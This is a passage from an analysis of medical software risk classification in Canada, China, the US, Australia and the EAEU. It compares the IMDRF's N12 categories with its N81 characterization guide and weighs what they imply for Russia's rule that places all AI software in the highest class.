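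In Canada, using AI does not raise the class of medical software. One of Health Canada's examples is software that uses AI to tailor mental health treatment, including the doses of medicines. It is in class II if a clinician uses it at routine appointments, and in class III if a hospital uses it for patients in an acute psychiatric crisis. The class depends on the clinical situation, whereas under the AI rule both versions would be in class 3.

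Canada also excludes some decision support software from regulation, using four criteria that it aligned with the US criteria where it could. Unlike the US exclusion, the Canadian one can cover software for patients. For example, Health Canada does not regulate a chat program that asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to see a pharmacist, a doctor or an emergency department. In the United States, the same program would probably be a device because patients use it.

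N12's information axis also helps set this outer boundary. Software that only informs generally meets the third Canadian criterion, while software that diagnoses, treats or drives clinical management generally does not. The "informs" row in the table is still useful because software that only informs can fail another criterion, for instance by analysing images.

In Canada, whether software is a device can also depend on how new its method is. A calculator that uses well-established public models to score the risk of heart disease in obese people is not a device. A program that predicts diabetes with a new algorithm is in class II, because it gives the doctor a diagnostic result that the doctor could not otherwise get. Health Canada excludes the established calculation because doctors already use it and can check it themselves. Roszdravnadzor's letter has a similar exclusion for set formulas,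 but its reason is less clear.

### China: what the software does and how mature its algorithm is

China has three classes, and the third is the strictest. Its regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), issued principles for AI software in July 2021. According to *Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products* (Mok, 2021), they cover standalone software that uses AI on medical device data for a medical purpose. This is mainly objective data that a medical device has produced, such as a CT scan. A program that works only from symptoms a patient types in would probably fall outside this definition.

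The class depends on two questions, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, summarise as follows:

| Algorithm | Assists clinical decisions | Does not assist clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low maturity | III | II |
| High maturity | II or III, as the device catalogue specifies | II or III, as the device catalogue specifies |

An algorithm has low maturity if it is not yet on the market for the medical use in question, or if nobody has fully shown that it is safe and effective. Assisting decisions includes recognising features of a lesion, judging whether it is malignant, advising on medicines and planning treatment. Processing data and taking measurements for a doctor's reference do not count.

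The AI rule in Russia and the EAEU makes neither distinction. A new neural network that only measures tumours is in class II in China but class 3 in the EAEU. If it also judges whether the tumour is malignant, it is in the highest class in both. China therefore puts AI that leaves the judgement to a doctor in a lower class than the EAEU does, and reserves its highest class for new AI that takes part in the judgement.

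It also allows the class to fall as evidence accumulates, which the AI rule does not. But high maturity only means that the developer looks up the product's class in the catalogue, and that may still be class III.

Maturity is also difficult to define. If a company retrains an established network on scans from a new hospital, it is unclear whether the algorithm is still mature. A developer who must plan clinical trials years ahead may not know which class will apply at the end. The grid avoids this uncertainty because it does not use clinical evidence to determine the class.

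Like the AI rule, the Chinese rule has the weakness of ignoring the clinical situation. It puts new AI that helps a doctor diagnose a mild rash in class III, the same class as new AI that helps diagnose a stroke.

Describing software as only an aid to doctors does not necessarily lower its class in China. A register published by the Beijing Municipal Government lists deep learning software that analyses lung scans to help triage patients with suspected COVID-19. The NMPA approved it in class III in March 2021, a few months before issuing the principles. According to the entry, doctors must not base clinical decisions on the software alone. Under the grid, a similar statement could place software without AI in the second type of information and lower its class.

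If the NMPA adopted N12, the classification of some software in China would still be unclear. APACMed's *SaMD classification policy recommendation* (2022), an industry report that uses N12 to examine Chinese practice, lists software that detects atrial fibrillation as an example of "treat or diagnose". The IMDRF had put its own example, an arrhythmia program, one level lower, under "drive clinical management".

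The NMPA classifies software without AI by its catalogue, which puts listed medical software in class II or III, according to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025). The NMPA revises the catalogue from time to time, and its *Announcement No. 132* (2025) changed the entries for 31 kinds of device. If a product moves from class III to II, the manufacturer keeps its certificate until it expires, then renews it in the new class. The NMPA also consulted on a draft revision of its general classification rules (2025), so a developer should check the current texts before relying on an old decision about a similar product.

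### What the US and Australian registers show

Registers of approved products can show how these rules work in practice. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, compared the two countries' official lists of devices with AI as they stood on 5 January 2026. Australia uses rules to classify each device, and its classes are similar to the EU's.

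| Class | United States (1,357 listings) | Australia (125 listings) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | None | 25 (20.0%) |
| Middle | 1,341 (98.8%) | 99 (79.2%) |
| Highest | 16 (1.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |

The middle row for Australia combines 51 class IIa listings with 48 class IIb listings. The lowest class includes two devices with a measuring function.

The US figures fit a system based on device types. They would be surprising if the FDA used the N12 table, since the listed devices range from measuring tools to stroke alerts. Nearly all listed AI devices are in the middle class in the United States, whereas Russia's AI rule always puts AI software in the highest class.

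The absence of US class I products is weak evidence that few exist. The FDA compiles its list from the summaries of its marketing decisions, and most class I devices need no such decision, so they cannot appear on it. Decision support software that falls outside device law is missing too. In Australia, manufacturers declare class I devices to the regulator, which can then list them. Some of the difference between the countries therefore comes from how each regulator builds its list.

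Listings also don't match products one to one, because the FDA may list each new version of a program separately, while one Australian entry can cover several models. When Rowe and colleagues combined repeat listings, the US total fell to 1,063 and the Australian total to 123. Both regulators find AI products partly by searching for keywords, so they may miss products whose descriptions never mention AI.

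The lists also cannot show whether a class is right. They contain no error rates or injuries, and a listing does not mean that any hospital uses the product. A large number of class II listings could reflect either good judgement by the FDA or too little caution.

### Three products in three systems

The next table applies the three systems to three of the EAEU's official examples. The EAEU puts these in classes 3, 2a and 1 if they don't use AI. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from the rules or from similar products.

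| Product | United States | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke software | II if it only alerts doctors; II or III* if it tells two kinds of stroke apart | III | III* with new AI; II or III* otherwise |
| Helping doctors diagnose arrhythmias | II* | II, perhaps III* | III* with new AI; II or III* otherwise |
| Remote monitoring of elderly patients, with alerts | II* | II* | III* if new AI recognises arrhythmias; II* if new AI only processes readings; II or III* otherwise |

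The US entries for arrhythmias and monitoring are based mainly on the register, which has 130 cardiovascular listings and 16 class III listings across all specialties. Even if all 16 were cardiovascular, at least 114 of the 130 would be in class II. This is good evidence for AI products but weaker for conventional ones, which the register does not cover.

In Canada, the stroke entry comes from an official example of software that analyses images to guide treatment in acute stroke. No official example matches the arrhythmia program. The IMDRF classed its own version as software for a serious situation, which would suggest class II, but class III would apply if a wrong result could put the patient in immediate danger. For monitoring, the closest Canadian example is class II software that sends a patient's blood pressure, heart rate and weight to a clinician and gives an alert when they leave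 a set range. Software that monitors an implant is in class III if a missed alert could lead to death.

The Chinese entries are based on the 2021 principles for new AI and on the catalogue's general range for all other software. The COVID-19 program supports class III for new AI that helps triage patients from scans, but it is for a different disease.

The same class number can mean different levels of scrutiny in different countries. Class III is the highest class in the United States and China but only the second highest in Canada. In the United States, a new class II stroke alert program needs a 510(k) and must meet the special controls, including accuracy tests. In China, companies register class II products with a provincial authority, while the NMPA itself approved the class III COVID-19 program. In Russia, even a class 1 program must pass an expert review, which most class I devices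 in the United States do not need before they go on sale.

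## 2024 to 2025: international regulators look beyond two axes

Eight years after N12, countries still classified the same software in very different ways. In 2022, the IMDRF brought new members into its software working group (Jacobs and Lamoureux, 2025, *SaMD Working Group Update*). Officials from the FDA and Health Canada chaired the group, which wrote N81, a guide to describing medical software and finding its risks. The draft appeared in January 2024 and the final version in January 2025.

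N81 covers more products than N12. It applies to any software that is a medical device or part of one, including a program built into a scanner.

### What the manufacturer describes

The description starts with a short statement of the intended purpose. The IMDRF suggests seven elements for it: the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the cases in which the software should not be used, and its function. The function covers the software's inputs, its outputs and how the outputs fit into the patient's care. For the arrhythmia program, the developer would have to state whether a cardiologist or a family doctor reads the result, and whether that doctor also sees the original heart trace.

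A longer description then covers fifteen features in four groups. For each feature, the manufacturer asks why it matters for the intended purpose and what dangerous situations could result from deliberate design choices and from failures. The IMDRF supplies questions to help with this, and the last column below gives examples of hazards based on them.

| Feature | What the manufacturer describes | Example of a hazard |
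|---|---|---|
| **Medical problem** | | |
| Medical purpose | Diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or another purpose, alone or alongside other methods | The software replaces a test that would have exposed its error |
| Disease or condition | How grave it is, and whether it is chronic or acute | A wrong answer leads to death or needless surgery |
| Patients | Everyone, or a particular group | The software works worse for some ages or ethnic groups |
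| **Context of use** | | |
| Users | Lay people, nurses, family doctors or specialists | The user lacks the training to understand the output |
| Setting | Home, general clinic or specialist hospital | Poor lighting or a lost connection spoils the result |
| Timing | Early, midway or late in the patient's care | The user has no time to check the basis of the result |
| Role | Whether the output adds to current practice or replaces part of it | Frequent alerts teach staff to ignore them |
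| **Function** | | |
| Type of output | A clinical interpretation or treatment, a suggested next step, or processed data | A yes-or-no answer hides a borderline case |
| Source of input | A person, a medical device, a health record or a consumer product | The data are inaccurate or don't represent the patients |
| Autonomy | How far the output affects care without a user's approval | Nobody sees an error before it affects the patient |
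| Explainability | Whether the user can follow the logic fully, partly or not at all | The user cannot tell a sound result from a faulty one |
| Destination | A person or another device | A machine acts on a wrong value without questioning it |
| **Change** | | |
| Control of changes | The software itself, the user or the manufacturer | Performance shifts between two checks |
| Reach of changes | One patient, one clinic, a region, a country or the world | An update that helps one hospital harms another |
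| Installation and updates | App stores, websites, phones, servers | Faulty copies stay in use after a recall |

The IMDRF also defines harm more broadly than injury. It borrows "reduction of effectiveness" from cybersecurity standards, so a program that biases doctors' decisions does harm even if nobody can identify an injured patient.

### The patients whom the doctor never sees

The longest example in N81 is a program that searches health records for adults with prediabetes. It uses a machine learning model to calculate how likely each patient is to develop diabetes. If the result is above a set threshold, a doctor sees the case and decides whether to order more tests.

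The IMDRF finds little cause for concern in most features. Prediabetes is not yet a disease, so an error is unlikely to cause death or irreversible decline. The work is routine, which gives the doctor time to look at the patient's data. The model does not change itself, and the developers check its performance every year, though it may be less accurate in some clinics than in others.

The program's autonomy is the problem, because the doctor reviews only the patients above the threshold. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have prediabetes, and the program finds 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The doctor then reviews 1,700 patients, 800 with prediabetes and 900 without. A blood test will correct the 900 false alarms, but the other 200 people with prediabetes are among the 8,300 patients the program never shows the doctor.

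A two-axis table does not capture this difference. N12 would probably put the program in category I, because the program recommends further tests in a non-serious situation, or in category II if the program counts as making the diagnosis. If the program did not use AI, the grid would probably put it in class 1. The low position in either table is justified partly by the expectation that a doctor will catch errors. A doctor can catch the 900 false alarms but never sees the results of the 200 missed patients.

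The harm this does depends on what would happen without the program, which the IMDRF describes in two different ways. In one place it says nobody would otherwise do the task, so the 200 patients are no worse off than before. Elsewhere it says the program replaces a manual review, during which a doctor might have found some of them. The IMDRF concludes that the new risks "may not have notably high impact", partly because routine care offers other chances to notice prediabetes.

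So the low category may well be right for this product, but the same design is more worrying for a more serious disease. One chest X-ray program might move suspicious images to the front of the queue while doctors still read them all. Another might withhold from doctors every image it classifies as normal. If both count as triage, they fall in the same cell in N12, but only the second can result in no doctor seeing an image that shows a tumour.

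### Three pairs of similar products

The IMDRF also compares pairs of programs that differ in one or two respects. In one pair of pain-relief programs, one supplements medicines for cancer patients during chemotherapy, and the other is for people with osteoarthritis who cannot take other pain relief. N12 ranks the chemotherapy program higher if the cancer determines the situation. But the IMDRF suggests that the osteoarthritis program could carry more risk, because those patients have no alternative if it fails.

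Another pair measures the severity of Parkinson's symptoms, one using data from a regulated medical device and the other using data from a consumer wearable. Both have the same purpose and patients, so they get the same N12 category and cell in the grid. But the developer doesn't control the wearable, and its maker could change how it measures tremor.

In the remaining pair of examples, the software shows trends from a wearable monitor to patients with heart failure. In one version only the patient sees the trends, while in the other a doctor does too. A doctor is more likely to understand a worrying trend, but the software must then present the same information clearly to two very different audiences. The IMDRF therefore warns against assuming that a trained user always makes a product safer.

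### N12 still stands

Many readers of IMDRF's draft *Medical Device Software* (2024) could not tell whether it replaced N12. The draft mentioned N12 in the introduction but left it out of the scope and the list of references. In March 2024, MiRa Jacobs of the FDA wrote in *SaMD Working Group Update* that the new document built on N12 and was not meant to replace it.

The European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, still saw "widespread confusion" a month later. EFPIA's *IMDRF SaMD WG Comment Form* (2024) contained several requests for a clear link between the two documents, with mixed results:

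| EFPIA's request | Final version of N81 |
|---|---|
| State that N81 supplements N12 and does not replace it | Included, almost word for word |
| Add N12 to the references | Included |
| State that classification depends on the risk before safeguards | Included, in different words |
| Explain how a program's ability to learn affects its N12 category | Not included |
| Add examples that link the features to categories I to IV | Not included |

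Other organisations may have asked for the same things, so EFPIA did not necessarily cause each change. EFPIA proposed that N81 elaborate on N12's "risk categorization framework", but the IMDRF wrote "characterization framework" instead, and a footnote refers to the part of N12 that lists factors for describing software. N81 therefore expands the list of factors and leaves the table of categories unchanged.

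N81 assigns no category to any product, including its own examples. The IMDRF states that the document is not guidance on classification and does not prescribe a single "correct" category. It doubts that rigid categories are always possible or useful, because the features affect each other and countries have different laws.

The final version has fifteen features, down from sixteen in the draft, because the IMDRF merged task automation with clinical autonomy. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) report in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* that the IMDRF also added a warning not to use the features as a checklist and a reminder to review the risks whenever the software changes.

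The new sentence about safeguards matches the grid, where safeguards do not lower the class either.

In 2024 Jacobs named a new risk framework based on N81 as a possible future project. The working group instead turned to plans that let a manufacturer agree on software changes with a regulator in advance, and the IMDRF published its document on these plans in August 2026. In March 2026, the IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026) still listed both N12 and N81. Industry also uses them together. APACMed (2025) relies on N12 for risk categories and N81 for describing software.

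### A quick class or a fuller description

A developer using N12 or the grid finds a cell by answering two questions. This takes little time, and a competitor or an examiner can repeat it. N81 has dozens of questions, and answering them does not give the developer a class.

A table covering all fifteen features would be too large to use. Even with only three levels per feature, it would have 3¹⁵ (more than 14 million) combinations, compared with nine in N12. A points system would be shorter, but someone would have to decide how many points a home setting is worth compared with an unexplained result, and the IMDRF expects such weights to vary from product to product.

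The table's advantage is smaller in practice because people disagree about which row or column applies. The four experts who voted on 69 health apps under the EU rules often chose different classes. A fuller description might help them by settling facts such as whether a doctor sees every result. But it would not settle how serious a disease must be to count as "high risk", and having fifteen features to weigh would give the experts more to disagree about.

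N81 is probably best used alongside a table. The two axes can set the class early, and the description can then show what the clinical trials should test. For the prediabetes program, a regulator could keep the low class but require a trial that also examines a sample of patients below the threshold. A trial of only the flagged patients would not detect the 200 whom the program missed.

This only works if somebody outside the company reads the description. N81 is voluntary, and the IMDRF accepts that not every question fits every product, so a manufacturer that would rather not consider missed patients can leave that question unanswered.

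### What it would imply for the AI rule

The IMDRF does not discuss the Russian and EAEU rule in N81, so any relevance the document has to that rule is inferred. Using AI is not in itself one of the fifteen features. Machine learning appears as one of several methods that a manufacturer might mention when explaining how a program reaches its results.

Zinchenko and colleagues gave three reasons for the AI rule, and each relates to different features. Opaque logic falls under explainability. Bias on new populations falls under patients, source of input and reach of changes. Continued learning falls under control of changes. A small, frozen decision tree would raise few concerns on any of these features, but the rule puts it in the same class as an opaque network that retrains itself every night.

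The prediabetes program is the clearest case. The AI rule would put it in class 3 because it uses machine learning, even though the IMDRF expects its added risks to be modest. If doctors wrote the scoring rules by hand and kept the same threshold, the program would probably be in class 1, although it would hide patients from the doctor in the same way. On this reasoning, class 3 is probably too high for the AI version, and class 1 gives no reason to look for the patients that the conventional version misses.

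N81 also does not support exempting a neural network from the AI rule just because it is built into a scanner, since its explainability and source of input may be the same as those of a network sold separately.

A defender of the AI rule could reply that the IMDRF lets each country set its own classes and accepts that regulators have "distinct philosophies". The IMDRF also treats unexplained logic as a source of uncertainty, which is a reason for caution, but only with software whose logic users cannot follow. Levchenko's proposal for Russia, with a base class and added requirements for AI, would fit N81 more easily than the AI rule.

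### Little sign of adoption in Russia

On 1 September, the IMDRF (2026) published its members' own statements about which documents they follow. Russia reported that it had implemented N12 but not N81, as it had a year earlier (IMDRF, 2025). Russia is the only one of the twelve full members in the 2026 list that has not implemented N81 at least partly. Six members, including the EU, the United States and Canada, report full implementation, and five, including China, report partial implementation.

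These statements are only a rough guide. "Implemented" means that a regulator follows all of a document's relevant elements, concepts and principles. Russia claims this for N12 even though its grid replaced the information axis, so "partly implemented" would be more accurate. The United States changed its N12 entry from "implemented" to "partly implemented" between the two reports. "Not implemented" can also mean that work has begun but is unfinished.

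Neither Russia nor China appears in the working group's member lists from 2024 to 2026. China has still partly adopted N81, so absence from the group does not explain much about whether a country adopts it.

The EAEU has no entry of its own in the report, and none of its rules appears to refer to N81. The Eurasian Economic Commission last rewrote its software rules in May 2023, eight months before the draft of N81 existed. It cited changes in IMDRF documents as a reason then, and could do so again. But the Commission had a finished table to adapt from N12, whereas with N81 it would have to decide which features should change a product's class, and by how much.
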